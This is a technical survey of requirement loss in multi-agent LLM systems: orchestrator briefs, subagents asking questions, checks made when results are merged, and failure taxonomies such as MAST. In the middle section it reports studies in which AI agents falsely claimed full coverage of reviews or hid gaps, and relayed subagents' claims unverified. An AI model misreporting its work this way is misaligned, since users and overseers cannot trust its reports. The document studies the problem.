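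In both studies, the agent with missing information took its instructions from a user rather than an orchestrator, so the 4.9% figure is not an estimate of how often subagents ask about a missing condition. A subagent may ask less often, because a brief from another agent looks like a finished specification and because the subagent's harness may give it no way to ask. But asking may also help more, because if the requirement got lost in the handoff, the orchestrator still has it and can answer in seconds.

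The coding subagents in AppSci-Bench worked from incomplete briefs, and at least one guessed a missing field name and finished its program. The audit covered only failures, so it doesn't show how often a subagent noticed a gap and raised it.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of questions at handoffs in *AgentAsk*. They examined 824 logs from multi-agent systems and attributed 29.1% of the errors between agents to missing information. They then trained a separate model to read each message as it passes between agents and decide whether to ask a question, which agent to ask and how to word it. The model learned first from a stronger model's examples, then from rewards for successful tasks, with a penalty for asking too many questions. Across five benchmarks, it improved accuracy by up to 4.69% and added less than 10% to time and cost.

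This suggests that a short question at the handoff can prevent some errors with little extra work, though the 4.69% gain is the best result, not the average. The finding does not show that subagents would ask such questions themselves, because an outside model asked them. The gain also comes from preventing errors other than missing information, such as two agents using the same name for different things.

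An agent can find a gap more easily if it has a list of what should be there. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company with 11 specialised agents, three of which check requests against written policies. In some tasks, a detail that a policy required had been deleted, and the agent had to flag it as missing. A subagent researching pumps has no policy on what a price should include, so a gap in its brief is harder to notice.

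No study appears to have removed a requirement from an orchestrator's brief and counted how often the subagent asked for it.

### Whether a subagent can ask

Claude Code's main agent can ask the user multiple-choice questions with the `AskUserQuestion` tool. According to Anthropic, Claude Code removes this tool from every subagent except a fork, even if the developer lists it in the subagent's definition.

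A subagent with an incomplete brief may be able to question the orchestrator. Subagents normally run in the background, where they keep the `SendMessage` tool, which can reach the agent that launched them. But a subagent receives the list of agents it can message, including the main one, only if at least one other agent in the session has a name. If the charity's three researchers have no names, each may have the tool without being told that it can message the main agent.

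Claude Code passes a background subagent's permission requests to the user. If the brief left out the ban on contact and the subagent needs approval to send an email, the charity will see the request and can refuse it. This safeguard covers only actions that need approval under the permission settings. A subagent that read a price list without checking the delivery page would not trigger a request.

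A subagent can also stop early and put its question in its report. The orchestrator can then resume the subagent with the answer, and the subagent keeps its full history. This is less dependable with the built-in Explore and Plan subagents, which can finish without giving the orchestrator the ID it needs to resume them.

Some smaller toolkits give subagents an explicit way to ask questions. Vstorm's `ask_parent` function, for example, lets a subagent ask the orchestrator a question and wait for the answer before it continues. Developers turn the function on for each subagent and set a maximum number of questions. Vstorm suggests one or two for simple tasks and five to ten for exploratory work. Quarry Systems' *Handle a needs_input pause* describes a method in which the subagent stops with a question and the orchestrator gets an answer from a person or another agent. The orchestrator then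 starts the subagent again with the answer and the partial work. The documentation for these features gives no evidence on how often subagents use them well.

The harness seems to affect how often agents ask. In Ji and colleagues' runs, Codex-5.1-mini asked 31.8% of the time in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking a more obvious option, but they did not test this separately. In Huang and colleagues' runs with missing constraints, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked 25.7% of the time in the NullClaw harness and never in OpenClaw. A developer who wants subagents to ask may therefore have more success changing the harness than waiting for a better model, although no harness in Huang and colleagues' study made questions about missing constraints common.

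### When a question is worth its cost

The main drawback of asking a question is delay. In Anthropic's developer kit, when the main agent asks a question, work pauses until an answer arrives, and Anthropic warns that the pause can last indefinitely. If a subagent's question reaches the charity on a Friday evening, the comparison may wait until Monday.

Questions can also delay one another. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models one person who supervises many agents, is available only some of the time and can answer at most one question per period. A question that an agent could have resolved from existing records may then hold up one that only the person can answer. An agent can reduce delays by continuing with work that doesn't depend on the answer, and by withdrawing the question if it finds the answer first. The pump researcher, for example, could collect technical specifications while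 waiting to hear about delivery.

Sending questions to the orchestrator first avoids many interruptions to the user, who needs to be asked only when there is an elicitation gap. *MAC* (2025), a framework for conversational assistants, treats the choice of which agent should question the user as a design decision, because leaving it to a specialist can add delay and extra turns. In the pump example, the orchestrator can find the delivery condition in the charity's message and pass it to all three subagents, which might otherwise each ask for it.

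The orchestrator may answer a subagent's question with a guess. In *Lost in Delegation*, orchestrators added details to their briefs that were often wrong for recent books, and nothing would stop them from doing the same in a reply. A wrong reply could be worse than no reply, because Claude Code subagents treat messages from the agent that launched them as normal instructions. The subagent would then stop treating the point as uncertain and would have no reason to mention it in its report. An answer is fairly safe if the orchestrator can find it in the original request. If it can't, it should ask the user or tell the subagent that the point is still open.

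Whether to ask also depends on what happens if the default is wrong. For the pump price, the subagent could report "€1,450, excluding delivery". That causes no delay, and the orchestrator can compare it with the charity's request and send the subagent back for the missing figure. But before emailing a supplier or deleting a database, the subagent needs to ask, because a note in the report would come too late. Ji and colleagues' results are discouraging, because their agents asked about as often when a mistake would have been contained as when it would have spread.

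## Merging results without checking the original request

The merge is the orchestrator's last chance to catch a lost requirement before the user sees the result. It can do this better than the subagents could, because it normally still has the original request in its context, but it has to reread that request. If it checks only whether the three reports are finished and fit together, it may miss the omission.

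### When finished parts add up to the request

A job can be unfinished even after every subagent has done its part, because some requirements apply across the parts or to the merged result. Four of the charity's requirements apply to each of the three subagents, which makes 12 obligations. The requirement for identical test criteria adds one that applies across the parts, and the page limit adds one for the merged result, so there are 14 in all.

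Let R be the set of obligations in the original request, B₁, B₂ and B₃ the obligations in the three briefs, and W the obligations that the orchestrator itself enforces when it merges. If every subagent meets its brief, and the merge keeps what the reports got right, the result is sure to meet the request only if

R ⊆ B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ B₃ ∪ W

Every obligation has to be either in a brief or on the orchestrator's list. If all three briefs leave out delivery and the orchestrator enforces nothing at the merge, the briefs cover only 9 of the 14 obligations. The comparison could still meet some of the other five by luck, for example if a supplier's list price happens to include delivery.

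A plan can also cover the whole job but fail because the subagents don't do their parts. *Uno-Orchestra* (2026) gives the example of a user who had lost track of some code changes and wanted them back in the main branch. The orchestrator split the job into three subtasks. Two subagents gave general advice on using Git, the version-control tool, without looking at the user's repository. The third found the missing work and merged it into the main branch, but the merged code contained an error that produced no warning, and it failed the final test.

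### Three good reports and a failed comparison

Suppose that each pump researcher receives a brief like this one: "List supplier A's off-grid pumps, with prices in euros and a measure of performance. Use sources from 2026 and do not contact the supplier." The orchestrator has left out delivery and has not chosen the test criteria. The reports recommend one pump from each supplier:

| | Supplier A | Supplier B | Supplier C |
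|---|---|---|---|
| Price in the report | €1,450 | €1,520 | €1,600 |
| Delivery, which no report mentions | €310 | €120 | Included |
| What the charity would pay | €1,760 | €1,640 | €1,600 |
| Performance in the report | 30 litres a minute | 9,000 litres a day | Lifts water 40 metres |

All three reports follow their briefs, so the orchestrator has no reason to reject any of them. When it combines them, supplier A looks cheapest and supplier C most expensive, but including delivery reverses the order. The performance figures aren't comparable either, because litres a minute can't be converted to litres a day without knowing how long the pump runs, and the height of the lift is a different quantity. The finished table would still fit on one page and have an entry in every cell.

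### What each check can find

An orchestrator can check the work in three ways:

- A *report check* compares each report with the brief for that subagent.
- An *assembly check* compares the merged result with all the briefs.
- A *request check* compares the merged result with the original request.

The table shows which faults each would find in the charity's comparison, if the orchestrator carried it out perfectly.

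| Fault | Report check | Assembly check | Request check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A subagent gives a price in dollars, although its brief specified euros | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The orchestrator leaves supplier C out of the final table | No | Yes | Yes |
| All three briefs omit delivery | No | No | Yes |
| Each subagent chooses its own test criteria | No | No | Yes |
| The merged comparison is four pages long | No | No | Yes |
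| A subagent emails a supplier because its brief omitted the ban | No | No | Only with the trace |

Only a request check can find a requirement that is missing from every brief. The other two checks judge the work against the briefs, so they miss anything the briefs omit. Adding reviewers or using a stronger model would not help if they also saw only the briefs and the reports. They could not know that the charity wanted prices that included delivery.

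*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves a general version of this argument. An agent can be sure of acting correctly only if a single action is right in every situation that looks the same to it. Heng also tested this with 40 tasks in which a model had to work out the current value of a setting after several changes. The model solved all 40 when it could see the last change. When Heng hid that change, three values were possible, and the model got only 12 to 17 tasks right, whether it reasoned for longer, took on several roles or voted. Random guessing would get about 13 right. Adding one sentence stating the missing fact brought the score back to 40.

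Checking the merged results against the original request can't catch a condition that the user never stated, or one that compaction removed from the orchestrator's context before the merge. To find out whether a subagent took an action such as emailing a supplier, the orchestrator would also need to ask the subagents or read their traces.

The other checks are still worth doing. A report check can catch a price in dollars when one subagent finishes, before the others are done. The briefs may also contain useful instructions that the user never gave, such as which exchange rate to use, and a request check would not test those.

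Some systems give a separate agent the information it needs to check a result against the original request. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) breaks a task into a hierarchy of smaller ones, and a synthesizer combines the reports for one part of the task. The synthesizer receives those reports and the objective of that part, so it could miss a condition that appears only in the original task. A verifier then receives the proposed answer, the original task and the supporting reports. In the search system ArcticSwarm, agents also check an answer against each condition in the question. Its accuracy fell by 5.9 points without those checks, though its questions state their conditions in a few sentences, which makes the conditions easier to check than those in a long conversation.

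### Requirements that hold only between parts

The requirement for identical test criteria can be checked only by comparing the reports. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) examines systems that combine forecasts from several components. It proves that checking each component separately guarantees a consistent whole only if the constraints between components rule out nothing that those checks would allow.

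In the pump example, suppose each of the three researchers could choose one of four sets of criteria. Separate checks would accept all 64 combinations (4 × 4 × 4), but all three researchers would be using the same set in only four of them. Subagents running on the same model would probably agree more often than if they chose at random, but nothing would guarantee it.

Heng illustrates the problem with a task from TeamBench, a benchmark for teams of agents, in which a planner, an executor and a verifier shared a budget of 20 commands. Each agent had good reasons for its commands, but the team used about three times its allowance and went over the limit in all five runs. When the agents were shown the current count, they still went over in four of five runs. When the harness kept the count and refused the 21st command, the team stayed within the limit every time.

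That last result was guaranteed, because the agents could no longer run a 21st command. The more informative result is that average progress on the task did not fall, although five runs are too few to rule out a small drop. The method also requires something that software can count. A harness could enforce the charity's page limit this way, but it could not easily check whether two descriptions of a pump's performance use the same criteria.

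Comparing the parts two at a time can also miss a conflict. In one of Heng's examples, three agents record the length of a beam in metres, millimetres and inches. If one of them converts millimetres to inches by dividing by 25 instead of 25.4, the answer looks reasonable. The mistake becomes clear when the length is converted through all three units and back to metres, because 1 metre becomes 1.016 metres. Heng also had agents match terms across several vocabularies, with each agent seeing only part of the material. In 9 of 40 merges, two different terms ended up treated as the same term, and no comparison between two vocabularies revealed it. Checking the whole set removed all nine conflicts but reduced the quality of the repaired matches.

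If the orchestrator has put the same list of test criteria in every brief, a report check can confirm that each researcher used it. Heng similarly concludes that checking individual parts is enough when one central agent holds everything the parts share. Checking parts separately doesn't work for a requirement that depends on the combined results. If the charity had asked for three pumps costing at most €5,000 together, the orchestrator could give each researcher a third of the budget, but it might then reject an acceptable set in which one pump cost €2,000 and the others €1,400 each.

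Correct partial results can also be hard to combine. In *On the Reliability of LLM Orchestration Under Horizontal Knowledge Partitioning*, Osama, Ehab and AbuElkheir divided the clues of a logic puzzle among three agents. The solver must work out who lives in each of four houses, with which colour, pet and drink. One agent had the clues about things that go together, another those about neighbouring houses, and the third those about what is impossible. A language model planner chose which agent to ask next. It saw the remaining possibilities but not the clues.

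When the three agents were conventional logic programs, all their deductions were valid, but the planner kept asking unproductive questions. The system stopped after 31 rounds, only five of which had made progress. With language models as the agents, the same planner reached the right solution in 48 rounds when the clues were in ordinary wording and in 40 when they were written in a logic-programming style. However, the agents ruled out 4 possibilities in the first run and 12 in the second without justification from their own clues. Both runs would have passed a check of the final answer, even though the agents had broken the rule that each should reason only from its own clues.

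The detailed comparison rests on single runs of one small puzzle, so it doesn't show how often planners get stuck. An exploratory version with plan reviews and logical checks did solve the puzzle using the logic programs. The planner also never had all the clues, whereas the pump orchestrator has the charity's request but may not consult it.

### How the merge itself can lose information

Many systems have no special procedure for merging. *Context Cartography* (2026) describes one in which the subagents' results appear side by side in the orchestrator's context, with no mechanism to combine them or remove duplicates. The orchestrator has to sort them out as it writes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of training methods, covers two methods that teach models to merge results. Both use summaries written by a language model,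 which the survey calls "lossy and uncalibrated". A summary can drop a detail, and it may present a doubtful claim as confidently as a well-supported one.

Some results never reach the agent that needs them. *OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models a map of subtasks and asked them to assign the work to agents and list which results should go where. A simulator then counted the necessary transfers each plan left out. The models' averages ranged from 0 to 0.43 missing transfers per plan with 10 subtasks, and from 0.07 to 22.7 with 100. At 1,000 subtasks, Claude Opus 4.8 included only 44% of the necessary transfers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro included all of them.

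These transfers were between any two agents, not only to the one that wrote the final answer, and the models did not have to split up the task themselves. Ren and colleagues also found that complete transfers correlated with better results much more strongly than the number of agents did, but this relationship was partly built into their simulator, which lowers the quality score whenever a transfer is missing. The simulated scores correlated at 0.82 with scores from real runs in Claude Code, but that correlation is based on only six models and falls to 0.42 without one of them.

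In early versions of the research agent described in LangChain's *Open Deep Research* (2025), subagents wrote sections of the final report in parallel. This was fast, but the reports were disjointed because the subagents did not coordinate well. LangChain kept the subagents for research and moved the writing to a single model call at the end. That call receives all the findings, so it can use the same terms throughout and detect conflicts between findings. LangChain gives no measurements of the improvement.

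The final call also receives a research brief, which states the goal of the whole project. LangChain calls this brief the project's "north star". The agent writes it at the start by condensing its conversation with the user, including any follow-up questions and examples. A supervisor uses the brief to divide the work, judges whether the findings are sufficient and sends out more subagents if they are not.

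In LangChain's design, the supervisor compares the findings with the research brief, which is a summary of the original request. If the agent dropped the words "including delivery" when it condensed the charity's conversation, the supervisor would accept prices without delivery, and the final call could not detect the omission. The check would also miss any other requirement left out of the brief. Writing the brief before any work begins offers some protection, because a user who saw it could correct it.

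Each subagent also makes an extra model call to condense and clean up its findings before returning them, partly to remove irrelevant pages and failed tool calls. This keeps the supervisor's context short, but a failed call may be the only sign that a subagent couldn't open an important source. The same kind of information was lost in the Bochum study.

### A controlled test of delegation

Delegation can make the final result more complete, even if every handoff loses something. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) found this on a set of long review tasks. Agents had to examine a collection of files and write a one-page summary of what mattered. The five scenarios were a security audit, a review of cloud infrastructure, a release check for payment software, a review of 240 mathematical proofs, and a plan for a software team's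 next two weeks or so of work. The researchers had planted between one and four serious defects in each collection.

Six models did each task 20 times with instructions to use subagents for substantial parts of the work and 20 times with instructions to do everything themselves, for a total of 600 runs of each kind. A file counted as touched if at least one line found only in that file reached the main agent or a subagent. A review was incomplete if it left at least one file untouched. An incomplete review was misleading if the agent claimed to have covered everything or did not disclose the gap.

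In the table, the first figure in each cell is for solo runs and the second is for runs with subagents.

| Model | Files touched | Planted defects reported | Incomplete reviews | Incomplete reviews that were misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.0% → 93.2% | 27.7% → 53.7% | 74 → 57 | 60.8% → 84.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.5% → 99.7% | 69.7% → 95.7% | 28 → 6 | 75.0% → 83.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 84.2% → 97.8% | 54.7% → 75.7% | 57 → 22 | 64.9% → 100% |
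| GPT-5.6-luna | 93.3% → 99.2% | 44.7% → 58.7% | 61 → 22 | 95.1% → 90.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 84.6% → 95.5% | 41.3% → 51.3% | 75 → 64 | 93.3% → 100% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 90.7% → 98.4% | 61.7% → 82.7% | 47 → 24 | 95.7% → 100% |
| All six | 86.9% → 97.3% | 49.9% → 69.6% | 342 → 195 | 80.7% → 93.8% |

Every model touched more files and reported more defects when it had to delegate. The share of lines read also rose, from 67.0% to 87.3%. The number of defects reported matters most here, because a defect found by a subagent appeared in the final review only if the subagent reported it and the orchestrator kept it when merging. The extra reading more than made up for any defects lost in the handoffs.

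Solo agents stopped before they had read every file, even though each collection fit within every model's context. In LangChain's own tests, a single agent with several topics likewise made fewer searches on each before finishing. A subagent with a tenth of the files has less reason to stop early. The agents set their own level of effort, though, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation that delegation uses.

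The experiment is evidence against the view that delegation always loses information, but file review suits delegation well because an orchestrator can hand out folders and give every subagent nearly the same instructions. The experiment also did not measure whether requirements reached the subagents, so the briefs could have left some out. For example, a charity that asked for 300 supplier documents to be read might get better coverage from subagents but still receive prices that leave out delivery.

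### Claims that the work is complete

The rise in misleading reports from 80.7% to 93.8% applies only to incomplete reviews. There were far fewer incomplete reviews with subagents, so the number of misleading reviews fell from 276 of 600 to 183 of 600. Users were therefore less likely to be misled overall when the agent delegated, but if a review was incomplete, they were less likely to be told. Agents disclosed incomplete coverage in 66 solo runs and 12 runs with subagents.

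This does not prove that delegation makes agents less candid. The reviews that stayed incomplete with subagents may have been harder or longer, and in such reviews agents disclosed gaps less often anyway. Some percentages also rest on few cases, such as the six incomplete reviews by Claude Opus 5. Among the GPT models, nearly all incomplete reviews were misleading even without subagents, so the rate had little room to rise.

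With subagents, false claims of complete coverage fell from 34.5% to 16.3% of all runs, but reviews that left a gap unmentioned rose from 69 to 85. Claude Sonnet 5 accounts for much of the increase, with no such reviews in its solo runs and 14 in its runs with subagents. An orchestrator could produce such a review by merging good reports without checking the files they covered against the list in the request.

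The orchestrator might not detect that anything was missing. Smyth and colleagues combined the records of the main agent and its subagents to determine which files they had touched, but the main agent normally receives only the subagents' reports. If a subagent reported reading a whole folder after opening only half of it, the orchestrator could repeat the false claim without detecting the error. The user would be misled whether or not the orchestrator had seen the gap. If it had, it would need to disclose the gap; otherwise, it would need better evidence from its subagents.

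The experiment also has to be kept apart from another set of runs in the same study, in which agents could choose whether to delegate. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 61 of 100 runs and Claude Fable 5 in 44 of 100. Taking both models together, the two sets of runs give quite different impressions:

| Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 | Without subagents | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Complete reviews, agents' own choice | 10 of 95 (11%) | 62 of 105 (59%) |
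| Complete reviews, controlled experiment | 69 of 200 (35%) | 121 of 200 (61%) |
| False claims of full coverage among incomplete reviews, agents' own choice | 63 of 85 (74%) | 24 of 43 (56%) |
| False claims of full coverage among incomplete reviews, controlled experiment | 82 of 131 (63%) | 52 of 79 (66%) |

When agents chose whether to delegate, delegation seemed to raise the share of complete reviews by 48 percentage points and to make false claims much less common. In the experiment, the rise was 26 points, and false claims were about as common with subagents as without. The results probably differ because agents chose to delegate more often in some scenarios than in others, so the voluntary runs with and without subagents involved different kinds of work.

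Some of those voluntary runs still show careful merging. In one release check, Fable 5 used six subagents to read all 221 files, then reported that it had verified every serious finding against the source code itself. It found all four planted defects. In a planning task, it used seven subagents to read 519 files and found all three defects, one of which was that an engineer had too much mandatory work. Spotting that problem meant comparing several commitments with the engineer's available time, so checking each commitment separately would not have revealed it.

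Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a review by another Claude model, which concluded from internal reports and preliminary measurements that Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable but did not report how often this happens. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that the new model falsely claimed to have finished a task less often than earlier ones. However, the automated audit behind many of the card's findings included relatively little work with several agents, so it is unclear how far the improvement extends to an orchestrator merging other agents' reports.

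## What failure taxonomies count as a lost requirement

Researchers who study why agents fail often read the traces of many runs and sort the faults with a taxonomy, a fixed list of labels. It is hard to count lost requirements from these labels because most of them describe the visible fault, which may appear long after the requirement was lost. If the charity's comparison leaves out delivery, one reader may record that the agents disobeyed the request, and another that nobody checked the result.

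### How the MAST labels came about

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which several later studies use. Six experts read more than 150 traces from five systems. They noted problems as they found them instead of starting with a list of faults, compared new notes with old ones, and continued until further traces added nothing new. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor specification, misalignment between agents, and weak verification.

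Three of the annotators then checked whether they applied the labels in the same way. They measured this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of decisions on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses the label. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On the first five traces they reached only 0.24. They rewrote the definitions and scored 0.92 and 0.84 on two fresh sets of five traces, which gives the average of 0.88 that the paper reports.

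The correction for chance matters because most labels are absent from most traces. When Cemri and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 language model apply the labels, it matched the human annotators on 94% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.77. These figures imply a pₑ of about 0.74, meaning that chance alone would produce agreement on about 74% of decisions. The model found 77% of the failures that humans had marked, and humans had not marked about one in six of the failures it reported. A model labelled the full dataset of 1,642 traces from seven systems.

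Annotators can apply a label consistently, and so reach a high kappa, even if the label doesn't identify where a requirement got lost. For example, two annotators can agree perfectly that a comparison breaks the charity's request without either having opened the briefs the orchestrator wrote for its subagents.

### The labels closest to a lost requirement

Six of the 14 labels could cover a lost requirement. The shares below come from the April 2025 version of the paper, which covers just over 200 traces.

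| Label | What it covers | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the task specification | The work breaks a requirement of the task | 11.0% |
| Loss of conversation history | An agent loses earlier context | 3.3% |
| Failure to ask for clarification | An agent acts on a wrong assumption instead of asking | 11.7% |
| Information withholding | An agent does not pass on something another agent needs | 1.7% |
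| No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 6.8% |
| Incorrect verification | Somebody checks the result and gets it wrong | 6.7% |

In the final version, disobeying the specification accounts for 11.8% of failure labels and loss of conversation history for 2.8%. These are not percentages of runs, because one run can have several labels and the 14 shares add up to 100%.

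The "disobeying" label can apply even to an agent that didn't know the rule. Cemri and colleagues list four possible causes: badly designed roles and workflows, a poor user prompt, a model that misunderstood its instructions, and a model that understood them but did not comply. A pump researcher who ignored the words "including delivery" (an implementation error) could therefore get the same label as one who never received them (a handoff loss).

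Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev, a system of agents that play roles in a software company, for a standard version of the word game Wordle with a daily five-letter word. The program it wrote drew on a small fixed list of words. They then explicitly asked for a new random word each day and no fixed word bank, but ChatDev still wrote a fixed list. They attribute the failure to the system's design, because a clearer prompt had not helped. That is plausible, but a reader can't tell whether the new instruction reached the programming agent without seeing what was in that agent's context.

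### The phone agent and the username

The paper's example of information withholding comes from AppWorld, where a supervisor directs agents that each operate one service, such as email or music. The supervisor told the phone agent to log in with an email address and a password. The phone agent opened the documentation for the login function, which describes the username as the account's phone number. It tried the email address anyway, got an error, and told the supervisor that the credentials were incorrect. It asked for the right ones but didn't mention that the username had to be a phone number. The supervisor did not ask what was wrong with the username, and the task failed after repeated failed logins.

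The subagent should have passed the missing information up to the orchestrator, as with the blocked web pages in the Bochum study. The supervisor never knew the required format, so this is not a handoff loss in the sense used for briefs. Withholding is also only one way to describe the failure. The phone agent failed to use what it had just read, and the supervisor failed to seek clarification, as Cemri and colleagues point out. The phone agent did ask the supervisor a question, but it didn't mention the required format, which would have let the supervisor answer.

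### One missing price condition, three labels

Suppose that all three pump briefs leave out delivery. Supplier A's researcher reports €1,450, and the orchestrator puts that price in the comparison. An annotator could label the failure in at least three ways, depending on which part of the trace seemed most important:

| What the annotator looks at | Label | What a developer might then fix |
|---|---|---|
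| The orchestrator knew about delivery and left it out of the brief | Information withholding | How the orchestrator writes briefs |
| The subagent assumed that delivery didn't count | Failure to ask for clarification | When subagents ask questions |
| The comparison does not meet the charity's request | Disobeying the task specification | The model, or the system as a whole |

Each label is defensible, but only withholding places the fault in the brief. Telling subagents to ask more questions would probably not help, because nothing in the brief looks incomplete. An annotator might add incomplete verification, since the orchestrator never compared the result with the request. Cemri and colleagues say that a fault belongs to the place where it began, even if a verifier later misses it, so incomplete verification should not replace the other labels.

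MAST allows several labels per trace, so a thorough annotator could apply all of these labels and count one lost condition three or four times. This may partly explain why failures to ask outnumber cases of withholding by seven to one. When a fact is missing, a reader can easily see that an agent guessed. To record withholding, the reader must also show that another agent had the fact, which means searching a different part of a trace that averages 15,000 lines.

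### Why the shares are not a rate of handoff loss

The rate of handoff loss would be the number of requirement copies missing from the briefs divided by the number the briefs should have contained. In the pump example, three of the 12 copies are missing, so the rate is 25%. MAST doesn't count requirements or handoffs, so neither its 1.7% figure for withholding nor the 41% total for all six labels in the table is a rate of handoff loss.

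The mix of systems is another obstacle. AppWorld and Magentic-One have a central agent that directs specialised ones, and HyperAgent has a planner with a similar role. MetaGPT passes work from one agent to the next in sequence, and AG2 lets developers arrange agents as they like. A requirement can get lost in any of these systems, but the loss doesn't always happen in an orchestrator's brief. The models date from 2023 to 2025 and include GPT-4o and CodeLlama, so the shares are weak evidence about current orchestrators.

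Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, used MAST to label 310 runs of an agent that diagnoses faults in live computer systems, with somewhat newer models. GPT-OSS-120B lost its conversation history in 24% of runs, Kimi K2 in 7%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. These are shares of runs, whereas Cemri and colleagues' 2.8% is a share of failure labels. Failed runs with GPT-OSS had 5.3 kinds of failure on average. If every run had that many, a failure present in 24% of runs would make up only about 4.5% of the labels, so most of the gap between 24% and 2.8% comes from the different denominators.

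Many of the faults also turned up in runs that succeeded. Agents often broke instructions about format or step order and still found the cause of the outage. A developer therefore cannot tell from the disobedience label whether the user lost anything. It is also sometimes unclear which faults are serious. Sebin and colleagues call incorrect verification the clearest example of a fatal flaw, then list it among the recoverable ones. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tried to match three of its own cases to MAST, and one did not fit any single label cleanly.

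### Two changes to ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues used the taxonomy to choose improvements for ChatDev. When they clarified the description of each agent's role, without changing the model or the user's prompts, success rose from 25.0% to 34.4% of 32 programming tasks. In a separate test, adding a step that checked the program against the task's high-level aims raised success from 25.0% to 40.6%. ChatDev's existing checks had mainly covered the code, such as whether it compiled. The second result is more relevant to lost requirements because the added step resembles a check against the original request.

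The two gains amount to only three and five tasks. If a change had no effect and each task whose outcome switched was equally likely to improve or get worse, three switches would all be improvements one time in eight, and five would be one time in 32. The evidence is weaker if some tasks did get worse. The agents that verify the work also got new instructions when the roles were rewritten, so the 9.4-point gain does not measure the effect of clearer roles alone. Cemri and colleagues take the results as a sign that system design matters but that simple fixes are not enough, since most of the tasks still failed.

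### Naming the agent and the step

Other researchers try to locate the fault instead of naming its type. Zhang, Yin and colleagues built the Who&When dataset from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems (*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, 2025). For each run, experts marked one agent and one step as responsible.

They chose the step with a counterfactual. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake by agent i at step t is a *decisive error* if

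Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with that mistake corrected) = 0

The steps before t stay the same, and later steps adapt to the correction. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. In the pump example, the comparison could have been fixed by correcting the briefs, by a subagent looking up delivery, or by a proper check at the merge. The briefs count as the mistake because they came first. The rule also assumes that only one agent acts at a time, which isn't true when an orchestrator starts three subagents at once.

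The experts applied the rule by judgement. Three of them spent about 84 hours on the 184 runs and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own answers, which they settled by discussion. Zhang and colleagues note that often several agents make mistakes, and that deciding which mistake is the most serious can be subjective.

In 2025, the best method using GPT-4o identified the agent responsible for a failure in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for identifying the responsible step was right in 14.2%. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models in October 2026 in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. Short runs average nine steps and long ones average 29.

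| Model | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |

This is a large improvement, but even the best model pointed to the wrong step in about three in five long runs. The percentages imply a test set of 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 in the last column is a single run.

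Part of the difficulty may be getting a model to state what it has already worked out. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small open models. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of short runs, while the best of three ways of asking the model directly found it in 14.3%. But the classifiers were trained on labelled runs from the same dataset, so they may partly have learned where mistakes tend to occur. *StepFinder* (2026), a trained model that also beats prompted language models on Who&When, is designed to prioritize early steps. *ASCon* (2026) reports higher accuracy, 81.6% for agents and 63.9% for steps, but on a different main test.

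### What the agent saw, and who should have caught it

To tell a handoff loss from an implementation error, an investigator has to know what the subagent could see. Who&When records what agents wrote but not everything they received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this missing input makes at least 21% of Who&When's cases impossible to attribute reliably. The paper introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three systems that includes each agent's full input, including its role prompt and the history visible to it.

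With the complete traces, their standard method named the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the system description, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Removing only the inputs reduced step accuracy to 19%, so most of the gain in step accuracy came from seeing each agent's inputs. In Magentic-One, the method found only 8% of faults in the first third of a run, compared with 52% in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early mistake in splitting up or assigning the work may not show until something else fails. Orchestrators write many of their briefs early, so requirements lost at handoff may be among the hardest faults to trace.

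TraceElephant also assigns blame differently from Who&When. If a later agent has the explicit job of catching a mistake, TraceElephant treats the run as recoverable until that agent misses it, and blames the missed check. Suppose the charity's orchestrator has instructions to check the comparison against the request. Who&When would place the error at the step where the orchestrator wrote the briefs, while TraceElephant would place it at the step where the orchestrator approved the merged result. Both would blame the orchestrator, but if a separate verifier had missed the mistake, TraceElephant would blame the verifier instead.

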